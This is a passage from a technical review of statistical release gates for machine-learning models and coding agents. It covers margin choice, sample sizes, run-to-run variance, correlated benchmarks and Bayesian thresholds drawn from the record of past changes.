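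Relative margins usually need more data than absolute ones. In an example from Redfors, where both treatments have an event rate of 7.5%, an absolute margin of 3 percentage points needs 3,300 patients for 90% power and the corresponding relative margin of 1.4 needs 4,640. Redfors calls the benefit of the smaller sample an illusion, because if 6% of one group and 9% of the other have bad outcomes, the increase is 50% however it is reported. Designers who can't run the larger trial should openly choose a looser relative margin.

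This argument is good where failures are rare, but it does not hold at every failure rate. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) compares a rise from 5% to 10% with a rise from 45% to 50%. Both add 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, so an investigator who cares only about that number should treat them alike. Many investigators would find the first rise worse. A relative margin reflects that judgement, but a margin that permits doubling at 5% also permits a rise from 45% to 90%.

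In two trials discussed in the paper, the investigators misjudged how common bad outcomes would be. In ISAR-SAFE, bad outcomes were much rarer than expected. The result met the absolute margin but was consistent with a threefold increase in risk, and the investigators did not conclude non-inferiority. In OVIVA, a trial of oral against intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections, treatment failures were more common than expected. The investigators had planned for a failure rate of 5% and were willing to accept 10% with the oral drugs. The observed rate was 12.5%. Keeping the 5-point margin would have allowed 17.5% with the oral drugs, and keeping the twofold ratio would have allowed 25%. The investigators settled on 20%.

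Quartagno and colleagues propose setting a curve in advance that gives the acceptable new rate for every possible old rate. Their preferred curve keeps the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates constant, which puts it between the absolute and relative margins. For OVIVA it gives 19.5%, close to what the investigators chose. The arcsine scale also keeps the sampling error roughly constant whatever the old rate, so the test has about the same power even if the old rate is not what was expected. For an expected rise from 5% to 10%, the arcsine margin needs 568 patients per group, compared with 400 for the absolute margin and 832 for the relative margin.

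An improvement gate can use the same curve. If it requires 5 points at an old score of 60%, it requires 4.3 points at 20% and 2.0 points at 95%. On the 200-task set in the first table, these gains are between 1.3 and 1.5 standard deviations at all three scores, while the 5% ratio margin ranges from 0.4 to 3.2. The curve does not account for the size of the set, so the team still has to consider size when choosing the 5 points.

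The team also has to fix the curve before it sees the scores. Quartagno and colleagues warn that choosing a new margin after observing the old treatment's rate makes false acceptances more likely. Even with a curve fixed in advance, adjusting the margin to the observed rate makes false acceptances slightly more likely when researchers report the difference in points, so Quartagno and colleagues suggest a somewhat stricter significance level.

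### The KinyaMed triage gate

Some gates compare the candidate with a trivial strategy instead of the incumbent. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes one for a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda into critical, urgent and routine. No clinic has used the system, and Bayizere offers its figures as evidence about the gate, not about the quality of any model.

The first version of the gate required only that the classifier label at least 95% of the truly critical cases as critical. One configuration passed with 97.5% by also labelling 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent cases critical, so it barely distinguished the two classes. Another configuration, which still distinguished all three classes, failed.

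Bayizere had written a separate check for this failure, which flagged classifiers that caught at least 90% of critical cases but had a precision below 0.5, meaning that fewer than half of their "critical" labels were correct. The faulty configuration had a precision of 0.5337, so the check did not flag it. But the trivial strategy of labeling every critical and urgent case critical has a precision equal to the critical share of those cases, which on this set was 8,962 of 16,755, or 0.5349. The configuration scored slightly below that. A fixed limit of 0.5 misses the trivial strategy on any set where critical cases outnumber urgent ones.

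The replacement gate keeps the 95% condition and adds two more. One requires an average score across the three classes above two thirds, the most a classifier can reach if it ignores one class. The other requires the candidate's precision to exceed the trivial strategy's precision on the evaluation set by at least 0.10, which here means a precision of at least 0.6349. Bayizere derives the floor exactly but calls the 0.10 a placeholder, because nobody has made the clinical judgement of how many false alarms a clinic can tolerate.

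Because the floor depends on the mix of cases, the same classifier can pass on one set and fail on another. If critical cases make up 30% of the critical and urgent total, the required precision is 0.40. At 85% it is 0.95, and above 90% it exceeds 1, so no classifier can pass. The gate then reports "NOT COMPUTABLE" instead of rejecting the candidate. MLflow, by contrast, reports an ordinary failed check when a ratio margin is above its ceiling.

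An error-reduction margin would avoid the impossible requirement. On this set, 0.10 is about 21.5% of the distance between the floor and perfect precision. Requiring the candidate to close that share of the distance would give the same threshold here, but a threshold of about 0.96 where critical cases make up 95% of the total. This margin would not fix the shortage of data. A program generated all 17,942 rows of the evaluation set by adding openings, times and closing phrases to nine sentences. Bayizere's deployment gate counts sentences instead of rows, and it reports no result on this set.

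## How much test data a reliable gate needs

The calculations so far started with a given evaluation set and worked out a suitable margin. A team can also choose the margin and the tolerable error rate first, then calculate how many tasks to collect. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) do this in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. Their tool, ease.ml/ci, checks each new version of a machine-learning model before it enters a shared code base, much as ordinary software tools run tests on every change to a program.

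### From a written condition to a sample size

A developer writes the gate as a condition in a short configuration file, for example `n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01`. Here n is the new model's accuracy and o is the old model's, so the gate requires a gain of more than 2 percentage points. The 0.01 is the tolerance, the largest error in the measured gain that the developer will accept. The developer also sets a reliability, for example 0.9999, which allows a 0.0001 probability of a wrong verdict, and the number of decisions to be made with one test set, for example 32, or about one a day for a month. The tool uses these numbers to calculate how many labelled examples the team must supply.

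The basic calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. Estimating one accuracy to within ε, with failure probability δ, takes ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples. The tool estimates the two accuracies separately, so it gives each half the tolerance and half the failure probability. It also divides the failure probability among the 32 decisions. For a tolerance of 1 point and a total failure probability of 0.0001, this gives ln(2 × 32/0.0001)/(2 × 0.005²), or 267,385 examples.

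That figure is for non-adaptive decisions, where the developers never see the verdicts. The tool can hide them by sending them to an address that the developers can't read. In the fully adaptive case, the developers see every verdict and can fit the next model to the test set, so the tool allows for all 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures instead of 32 separate decisions. The requirement depends on the logarithm of this number, so it rises only 2.4 times, to 641,684.

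Both figures are far above the 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 decisions that Renggli and colleagues consider practical. Two to four engineers can label that many examples in a day at two seconds each.

### Undecided results

Suppose the measured gain under this condition is 2.5 points. The true gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 points, so it may or may not be above 2. A measured gain above 3 points clearly meets the condition, and one below 1 point clearly fails it. For results in between, the developer decides in advance whether to reject the candidate (fp-free mode, meaning free of false positives) or accept it (fn-free mode, meaning free of false negatives).

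| Mode | Measured gain required | Almost never accepts | Almost always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp-free | above 3 points | true gains of 2 points or less | true gains above 4 points |
| fn-free | above 1 point | true gains of zero or less | true gains above 2 points |

In fp-free mode, the 2-point condition is in practice a fraction margin of 3 points, so a true gain of exactly 3 points has about an even chance of passing. The fn-free mode still blocks useless changes here, but only because the tolerance is half the required gain. With a tolerance of 2 points, it would accept any measured gain above zero, which is the keep-if-better rule. Renggli and colleagues use fp-free for products whose users must not see quality drop, and fn-free for checks that only need to catch gross failures, such as a minimum accuracy check.

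*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after a change, can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. If the required pass rate is 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the 95% confidence interval around its 90% pass rate extends down to 79%. At the same pass rate, it would need about 200 runs to get a pass verdict. Allowing an inconclusive verdict is more informative than forcing a pass or fail, but a team that keeps adding runs and rechecking until the verdict changes will exceed the stated error rate, since every recheck is another chance to pass by luck.

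### Checking first how often the models disagree

Successive versions of a production model usually give the same answer on most examples. ease.ml/ci can first run both models on unlabelled data and count how often their predictions differ. If they differ on at most 10% of examples, the discordance rate is also at most 10%, which limits the variance of the measured gain. Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then allows much smaller samples. The table shows the number of labels needed for 32 decisions at a tolerance of 1 point and a reliability of 0.9999.

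| | Non-adaptive | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on disagreement | 267,385 | 641,684 |
| Models differ on at most 10% of examples | about 29,000 | about 67,000 |

For small tolerances, the non-adaptive figure in the bottom row is roughly 2q ln(4H/δ)/ε², where q is the limit on disagreement and H is the number of decisions. The figure is proportional to q, so a limit of 5% would halve it again.

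The team needs even fewer labels if it labels only the examples on which the predictions differ. A single decision then takes 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label.

Renggli and colleagues tried the tool on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to classify emotion in short messages. The test set had 5,509 items, and no two consecutive models differed on more than 10% of them. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items for the seven decisions, at a tolerance of 2 points and a reliability of 0.998. With the limit on disagreement, 5,509 were enough. The tool kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth under each of three versions of the condition, consistent with the models' test accuracies.

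A team saves labels only if a program can compare the predictions directly. Two coding agents almost never write identical programs, so the team has to run and grade both on every task to find where their results differ. The smaller bound still applies to agents, but running them, which is the expensive part, costs just as much.

Much of the remaining 29,000 is needed because the required reliability is very high. A single decision with a 5% error rate, 10% discordance and a tolerance of 1 point needs about 2,700 tasks under the normal approximation (1.645² × 0.10/0.01²). That is still more than five times the size of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks in which agents fix bugs in open-source software.

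### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies. They ran twelve coding-agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation of a single score was 1.5 points.

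Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses words) to zero did not remove the variation, because small differences in how servers round and batch their arithmetic can still change a word. In two runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, or word fragments, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and produced a faulty fix, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

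A standard deviation of 1.5 points for one run implies 2.1 points for the difference between two runs, or about 10.6 tasks out of 500. An unchanged copy of the incumbent would therefore pass a count margin of 5 about a third of the time, but a fraction margin of 5% only about 1% of the time. These figures also imply that two runs of the same agent would give different results on about 22% of tasks, close to the 20% discordance rate used in the earlier tables.

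*ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations-research problems, includes three runs of one unchanged agent, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro working inside the coding tool Claude Code. The agent solved 47 of the 107 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. On average, two of these runs gave different results on about 21% of the tasks, almost the same rate as in the previous benchmark.

Some agents vary much less between runs. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent repeatedly on 128 tasks, and its total changed by only 1.17 points between runs. The agent solved 83 of the tasks in none of eight runs and 10 in all eight, so all the variation came from the other 35. The total on a set like this varies less, but there are also few tasks on which a modest improvement could show up.

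Nguyen's attempts to improve this agent show that a small lead in a first test may disappear on new tasks. Three candidates beat the incumbent by 1.0 to 6.2 points in a first screening. On new tasks, the first two scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the incumbent. The third scored 4.10 points above it, but chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 4% of the time, and Nguyen had set a limit of 2.5% in advance. The third change may well be a real improvement that the test was too small to confirm.

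Variation can be just as large when an agent's output gets a graded score. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software started from the same state each time. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages (0.0095). Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A team would need about 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell them apart reliably.

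### More runs or more tasks

Repeating the evaluation reduces this kind of noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a 5% significance level with 80% power, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent on the full 500 tasks, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. But these runs only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

For a paired comparison, the two sources of noise combine as follows:

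variance of the measured gain = (T + R/k)/n

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of times each system attempts each task. R is the variance from random output, and T measures how much the true gain varies from task to task. More attempts per task reduce only the R term, while more tasks reduce both terms. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive a formula of the same form for the score of a single agent in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

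Suppose T is 0.04 and R is 0.16, which add up to the usual 20% discordance for single runs. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard deviation of the measured gain is 4.5 points. Four runs of each task reduce it to 2.8 points, and more runs can't reduce it below 2 points. Using the same 400 attempts per system on 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.2 points, so new tasks are a better use of the attempts than repeated runs, if the team can get them.

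When the test set can't be enlarged, as is often the case, repeated runs are well worthwhile. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that when the models are similar, random variation in their output usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two models trained from the same starting point, the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from random output. Averaging 36 runs would cut the total noise in that comparison to about a quarter. A deployment candidate usually closely resembles the system it would replace, so repeated runs are likely to help in the same way.

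Treating repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks is a serious mistake because it understates the score's standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulate an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Counting the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3. A team that used n = 400 instead of 20 in the count formula from the earlier section would set its margin too low for the evidence it has.

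*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026), a study of agents that improve themselves without supervision, tested a language model as a judge of customer-service conversations, using an exact check of the customer database as the reference. The judge wrongly passed 4 of 42 failed runs. If the runs were independent, the upper 95% confidence bound on its false-pass rate would be 20%. But all four errors came from the same task, which the agent had attempted four times. The 42 failed runs therefore provide about as much evidence as eleven independent tasks, and one error in eleven gives an upper bound near 37%.

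The same reasoning gives the smallest test that could show a low false-pass rate. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of failing tasks, the chance of seeing no false pass on m separate failing tasks would be 0.95^m. This chance is at most 5% when m is at least ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the test needs 59 failing tasks. If the judge passes none of them, a team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is under 5%. If it passes one, the team needs 93 failing tasks to make the same claim. Since only failures count toward these totals, an agent that solves 60% of its tasks has to attempt about 148 to produce 59 failures, and one that solves 95% has to attempt about 1,180.

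Separate tasks can also be related. Nguyen notes that coding tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. One of Nguyen's sets has 231 tasks from only 15 repositories. If the differences between two agents had a correlation of just 0.1 within each repository, those 231 tasks would give about as much information as 95 independent ones. Nguyen therefore treats the repository, not the task, as the unit of analysis.

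### Infrastructure and grading errors

More tasks and runs reduce random variation, but they don't reduce the error from running two systems under different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one unchanged model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. The score barely changed up to about three times the recommended resources. Beyond that, the extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

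Moving an unchanged agent from the strictest setting to the loosest would thus be enough to pass a 5% margin. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench tasks, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. A gate that compares a candidate's new score with the incumbent's score from last month has the same weakness, because the test conditions may have changed. The team should rerun both systems at the same time on the same machines.

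Missing results can also bias a comparison. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a gate counted 23 missing problems as failures for only one system, it could shift the comparison by up to 4.6 percentage points. Wang and Qi found that their benchmark software kept crashed conversations in the results, with an empty transcript and no score, and reported no error. They checked every set of runs for such gaps before comparing scores.

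Grading errors make real gains look smaller if the grader makes the same errors on both systems. If it passes a share a of failed attempts and fails a share b of successful ones, the measured gain is on average (1 − a − b) times the true gain. For Wang and Qi's judge, a was 10% and b was 21%, so a true gain of 5 points would appear as about 3.5, and a 5-point margin would in effect require a true gain of about 7 points. If the change makes the candidate's answers more persuasive without making them more correct, the measured gain is too high, and a larger test set doesn't correct this.

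Tests written as programs have faults too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some have tests that are too strict and reject correct work, and others have tests that are too loose and accept incomplete work. If every broken task rejected all attempts, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. The model with that score must therefore have passed at least 70 or so of the broken tasks, and a candidate's gain on such tasks may have little to do with its quality.

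### Requiring a candidate to pass r of k tests

Some release gates use several tests, such as a dozen benchmarks, each with its own pass mark. Teams commonly require a model to pass all of them. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many of the tests a model should have to pass, given that test errors tend to occur together.

Pollanen divides candidates into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In the main example, an unacceptable candidate has a 30% chance of passing each test, an acceptable one has a 5% chance of failing each test, and there are 1,000 unacceptable candidates for every 10 acceptable ones. If a candidate must pass 8 independent tests, an average of 1,000 × 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.07 unacceptable candidates and 10 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 6.6 acceptable ones get through. About 99% of the released candidates are then acceptable. Pollanen calls this share the gate's precision. With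 7 tests, it would be 97%.

Real tests are rarely independent, because a flaw that escapes one benchmark will often escape a similar one. Pollanen represents this with a latent factor, a hidden trait of each candidate that affects its result on every test. Candidate i passes test j if a hidden score exceeds a threshold:

S_ij = √ρ · θ_i + √(1 − ρ) · ε_ij

The trait θ_i has one value per candidate, while the noise ε_ij is drawn separately for each test. Both follow a standard normal distribution. For an unacceptable candidate, a high θ_i means that its flaw is hard to detect with any of the tests. The correlation ρ sets how much of the score is shared across tests. The tests' errors are independent when ρ is zero and the results become nearly identical as ρ approaches 1, so extra tests then add almost nothing. The thresholds keep the pass rates on a single test at 30% and 95%, whatever the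 value of ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed for 99% precision, if a candidate must pass all | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These figures are calculated from the model at chosen values, not measured on any real gate. They also assume that a single trait accounts for all the correlation, whereas real tests may share several weaknesses. The general direction is still believable, and the increase is large enough to justify measuring correlation before adding more tests.

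Pollanen also works through a release decision. A team has 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from training) and expects 10 to be acceptable. It has 12 benchmarks with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2. The table shows the expected results if the correlation is 0.2, as assumed, and if it is really 0.4.

| Benchmarks a checkpoint must pass | Acceptable kept (ρ = 0.2) | Unacceptable released (ρ = 0.2) | Precision (ρ = 0.2) | Unacceptable released (ρ = 0.4) | Precision (ρ = 0.4) |
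|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 57% | 25.7 | 27% |
| 11 of 12 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 79% | 12.8 | 40% |
| 12 of 12 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% | 4.3 | 62% |

No gate in the table reaches 99% precision, so a team with that target must either add tests or openly accept a lower standard. Relaxing the rule from 12 passes to 11 lowers precision by 15 points under the team's assumption, while being wrong about the correlation lowers it by 32. A gate that requires every test to pass would need 22 tests to reach 99% precision at a correlation of 0.2, and 216 at 0.4.

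### A fixed pass fraction or every test

As a team adds tests, a rule that requires every test to pass becomes more precise but rejects more acceptable candidates. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, an acceptable candidate passes all of 20 tests 36% of the time and all of 80 tests less than 2% of the time. Pollanen proves that the chance of passing every test falls to zero as the number of tests grows, for any correlation between tests below 1. Permitting one failure only delays the decline, since an acceptable candidate would get through 80 tests just 9% of the time. A fixed number of permitted failures becomes stricter as tests are added, whereas a fixed count margin becomes more lenient as tasks are added.

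A fixed pass fraction works much better when the tests are independent. With enough tests, any fraction between 30% and 95% (the two pass rates in the example) accepts nearly all acceptable candidates and rejects nearly all the others. The lowest thresholds that achieve 99% precision are 15 passes out of 20, 24 out of 40 and 41 out of 80, and each accepts almost every acceptable candidate.

Correlation removes most of this advantage. At a correlation of 0.1, the rule for 80 tests rises to 64 passes and still keeps 99% of acceptable candidates. At 0.3, no rule reaches the target with 40 tests. With 80 tests, the only rule that reaches it requires candidates to pass every test, which rejects 72% of acceptable candidates.

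With correlated tests, a fixed fraction also leaves some errors that adding tests can't remove. In the same model at a correlation of 0.3, if a candidate must pass 80% of a very large number of tests, the noise in individual tests averages out and the hidden trait alone decides the result. About 1.2% of unacceptable candidates and 96% of acceptable ones have a trait favourable enough to pass. With 1,000 unacceptable candidates for every 10 acceptable ones, the team would release about 12 unacceptable candidates for every 10 acceptable ones, however many tests of the same kind it added. To improve that ratio, the team would need tests that fail in different ways.

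Pollanen recommends choosing the most lenient rule that meets the precision target, because this keeps the most acceptable candidates. Mandatory requirements should stay outside the count as separate checks. The team also has to estimate the correlation between tests separately for acceptable and unacceptable candidates. In a mixed pool, good models pass most tests and bad models fail most, so the tests appear correlated even if their errors are independent.

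A team can instead certify a rule directly, without the latent-factor model, by running it on candidates already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. In Pollanen's example, a team chooses among 20 rules with 95% confidence, and the chosen rule keeps at least 30% of acceptable candidates. If there are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, 99% precision allows a false-pass rate of about 0.003%, instead of the 5% used to get the figure of 59 failing tasks. By the same calculation, certifying that precision would take about 221,000 known unacceptable candidates, and the rule would have to reject all of them.

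## The margin that costs and past changes imply

The margins described so far limit the chance of a particular error, and a team has to choose that limit. Instead, the team can use the record of its earlier changes to find the margin that improves the deployed system most on average. The margin should be high if most past changes did harm, because a small measured gain is then probably luck, and it can be lower if past changes usually helped.

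### A fixed count from the record of past changes

Hu and Tang derive such a rule for a single decision. It assumes that the true effects of proposed changes follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The measured gain x has a sampling variance of v/n, where n is the number of tasks and v is the variance per task, which is close to the discordance rate. The best estimate of a candidate's true gain is then a weighted average of its measured gain and the mean past effect:

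estimated true gain = (s²x + (v/n)m) / (s² + v/n)

Accepting a candidate improves the system on average if this estimate is positive, so the best gate accepts when

x > −m(v/n)/s²

Multiplying both sides by n turns the measured gain into net wins and cancels n, so the candidate needs more than −mv/s² net wins whatever the size of the set. With an average change of −2 points, a standard deviation of 2 points and v = 0.2, the margin is 0.02 × 0.2/0.0004 = 10 tasks.

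The past record has the same weight as v/s² extra tasks, or 500 in this example. It is as if every candidate started with a net loss of 2% on those tasks, or 10 tasks. The candidate needs 10 net wins on the real tasks to offset that loss, however many real tasks there are.

In this example, only 16% of proposed changes are true improvements. The next table shows the total change in score, in points, from 100 separate decisions, assuming the effects add up. A gate based on the true effects would gain 16.7 points.

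| Gate | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | −32 | −6.5 | +9.5 |
| Fraction margin of 5% | −5 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Significance test at the 5% level | −0.3 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Count margin of 10 | +0.2 | +3.9 | +10.9 |

With 100 tasks, no gate gains much, because the noise (4.5 points) is more than twice the spread of true effects. With 1,600 tasks, the count margin accepts many useless changes, but the harmful ones it accepts have true losses close to zero. At that size, even keep-if-better outperforms the significance test, which rejects too many small improvements. The 5% fraction margin gains almost nothing on the largest set because hardly any candidate has a true gain of 5 points.

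Hu and Tang measured m and s in runs where Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. They scored every candidate on 600 separate tasks. In these runs, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. The table applies the formula to rewrites after the first, using both ends of that range.

| Model and task | m (points) | s (points) | Margin at v = 0.03 | Margin at v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
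| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sorting questions by type | −13.5 | 7.1 | 0.8 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school mathematics | −2.3 | 7.5 | 0.1 tasks | 0.8 tasks |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sorting bank customers' messages | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 tasks | 11 tasks |
| Qwen3.5-4B, sorting bank customers' messages | −1.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 tasks | 25 tasks |

The margin also depends on s, the spread of true effects, so the worst average effect does not lead to the highest margin. A test can easily tell good changes from bad ones when true effects vary widely, but if they are all close to a small loss, a large measured gain is almost certainly luck. The margin is inversely proportional to the square of s, so halving the spread quadruples the required count.

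### Adding the cost of a deployment

Hu and Tang's rule treats deployment as free. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, give a more general rule for online tests: adopt a change only if its estimated true gain exceeds the cost of adopting it, c. Neither paper works this out as a number of tasks under the normal model, but the algebra is short. Requiring the weighted average above to exceed c gives

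net wins > cn + (c − m)v/s²

The margin is therefore a fraction c of the set plus a fixed count. If a deployment costs as much as a 1-point drop in the score, the candidate in the example needs 1% of the set plus 15 tasks. That is 16 net wins on 100 tasks, 19 on 400 and 31 on 1,600. The fixed count rises from 10 to 15 because the 1-point cost also applies to the 500 imaginary tasks, which adds 5.

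The team has to express c in the same units as the score, which takes some judgement. Besides engineering time and the risk of a switch, c can include the improvement lost if accepting a change ends the search for something better. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) estimate that a false discovery in online testing loses 1.95% in lift (the relative improvement in the outcome), assuming that experimenters then stop looking. An agent that keeps proposing changes after each acceptance would not lose the full amount.

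When deployment has a cost, the margin also depends on how many changes are useless. Suppose that 70% of changes have no effect and the rest follow the distribution in the example. With no deployment cost, the margin stays at 10 tasks, because accepting a useless change does no harm. With a deployment cost of 1 point, the margin on 400 tasks rises from 19 to about 32, because many candidates that score well are useless and deploying each of those loses a point.

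### When a few changes have very large effects

Very large effects are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies distributions with fat tails, in which such effects are more common. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), analysed nearly 1,500 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The average change slightly lowered the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, while a few changes had effects many times the typical size.

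The draft proves that, on a large enough test, the best threshold depends only on the distribution of true effects near zero. Expressed in net wins, the margin approaches

−v · g′(0)/g(0)

where g is the density of true effects and g′ is its slope. This is again a fixed count, and for a normal distribution it equals −mv/s². The count is positive when slightly harmful changes are more common than slightly helpful ones. So the result that the best margin is a count doesn't depend on the normal distribution, but it does require noise much smaller than the spread of effects. Even Bing's tests, with about 20 million users each, are not that precise.

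Fat tails lower the best margin on small test sets, because a very high score on one is more likely to come from a rare big improvement than from extraordinary luck. Suppose 1 change in 20 comes from a distribution with the same mean loss of 2 points but a standard deviation of 15, and the rest follow the usual example. The best margin is then about 4 tasks on a set of 25, 7 on 100, 9 on 400 and 10 on 1,600. In this range, the best margin in tasks grows with the size of the set, somewhat as it does in a significance test.

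This argument depends on large improvements, but the large effects in Hu and Tang's runs were mostly losses, because an occasional rewrite was catastrophic. Such losses can cause the opposite error, making the normal formula's margin far too small. Suppose that 95% of changes have a mean loss of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1, while the other 5% lose about 40 points. The overall standard deviation is then 8.6 points, and the formula gives a margin of less than one task. But even a small test easily rejects the catastrophic changes, so the margin matters only for the ordinary ones, which need a margin of 20 tasks. A team should therefore look at the distribution of past effects before calculating s, and leave out catastrophic losses that any test would catch.

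Fat tails also change how a deployment cost affects the best threshold. For a distribution close to Bing's, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.47 standard errors if deployment costs nothing. A cost equal to a 0.01% gain raises it to 2.39, because most changes have effects too small to outweigh even that cost. A cost five times as large raises it only to 3.61.

### A positive average effect

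If past changes helped on average and there is no deployment cost, the margin is negative. With m at +2 points instead of −2, the gate in the example would accept any candidate with a net loss of fewer than 10 tasks, because the loss was probably bad luck. A deployment cost of 1 point changes the margin to 1% of the set minus 5 tasks. A candidate could then still pass with a net loss of fewer than 4 tasks on a set of 100, but would need more than 11 net wins on a set of 1,600.

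The average change is sometimes positive. When Hu and Tang's models started from a one-sentence instruction for sorting questions, the first rewrite raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points with the smallest model and 25.9 points with Qwen3.5-4B. Later rewrites mostly did harm, so a margin based on the first few changes would soon be too lenient. Hu and Tang also require a positive measured gain in every gate, a safeguard they added after a gate that estimated m and s during the run accepted candidates that had scored worse than the incumbent.

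### Several candidates at once

A team that tests several candidates with independent measurement errors can apply Hu and Tang's threshold, known as the Bayes rule, to the best one without raising the margin. The weighted average already corrects each candidate's score for luck, using only that candidate's own result. A significance test needs a stricter level when applied to the best of several candidates.

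In practice the errors are not independent, because all the candidates compete with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent was unlucky on this set, every candidate looks better than it is. Hu and Tang's full formula therefore uses the average score of the whole batch. In their runs, the shared error made up about half of the noise variance. With that share, four candidates and 100 tasks, the example gives these requirements:

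| Average measured gain of the four candidates | Net wins the best candidate must exceed |
|---|---|
| −2 points (as the past record predicts) | 5 |
| 0 points | 6.5 |
| +3 points | 8.7 |

A candidate with 7 net wins would pass if the batch averaged −2 points but fail if it averaged +3. When all four candidates do well, the most likely explanation is that the incumbent scored low by chance.

### Counting harm more heavily than gain

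The rule so far gives lost and gained points equal weight. Many teams would give losses more weight, since users may rely on what already works. If a lost point counts five times as much as a gained one, the margin in the example rises from 10 tasks to about 17 on a set of 100, 19 on a set of 400 and 23 on a set of 1,600.

The extra margin reflects uncertainty about the true gain. A candidate with an estimated gain of zero may be slightly better or slightly worse than the incumbent, and because losses count more than gains, the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. On very large sets, the margin approaches a fixed number of standard errors, as in a significance test. A team that uses a 5% test on such a set is acting as if a lost point mattered about 80 times as much as a gained one.

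### Estimating m and s

A team can estimate m as the average measured gain of past candidates, and s² by subtracting the noise variance, v/n, from the variance of those gains. The estimate of s² is poor with few candidates or small task sets. In the example, the gains measured on 100 tasks have a variance of 24 square points, of which 20 are noise. With 20 past candidates, the estimate of s² would be zero or negative about a third of the time. With 1,600 tasks per candidate, only about a quarter of the variance is noise, and 20 candidates give a rough but usable estimate.

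Azevedo and colleagues' 2019 guide describes another method, which splits each past test into two random halves and uses the result in one half to predict the other. If candidates that lead by 10 points in one half lead by only 2 on average in the other, most of the measured difference is noise. The method does not require a normal distribution.

The record should include rejected candidates, because the winner's curse inflates the measured gains of accepted ones. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) repeated eight online tests of popular website changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously reported, and only two were statistically significant in the expected direction. A team that estimated m from its past winners would set the margin too low.

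Records from another system may not transfer. In single decisions on 16 fresh tasks, Hu and Tang's calibrated gate gained an average of 0.25 points per decision when its m and s came from another model on the same task, while keep-if-better lost 0.62. When m and s came from a different task, the gate gained only 0.04 points, no more than a 5% significance test did. Over whole runs, the calibrated gates did not beat keep-if-better, as a later section describes.

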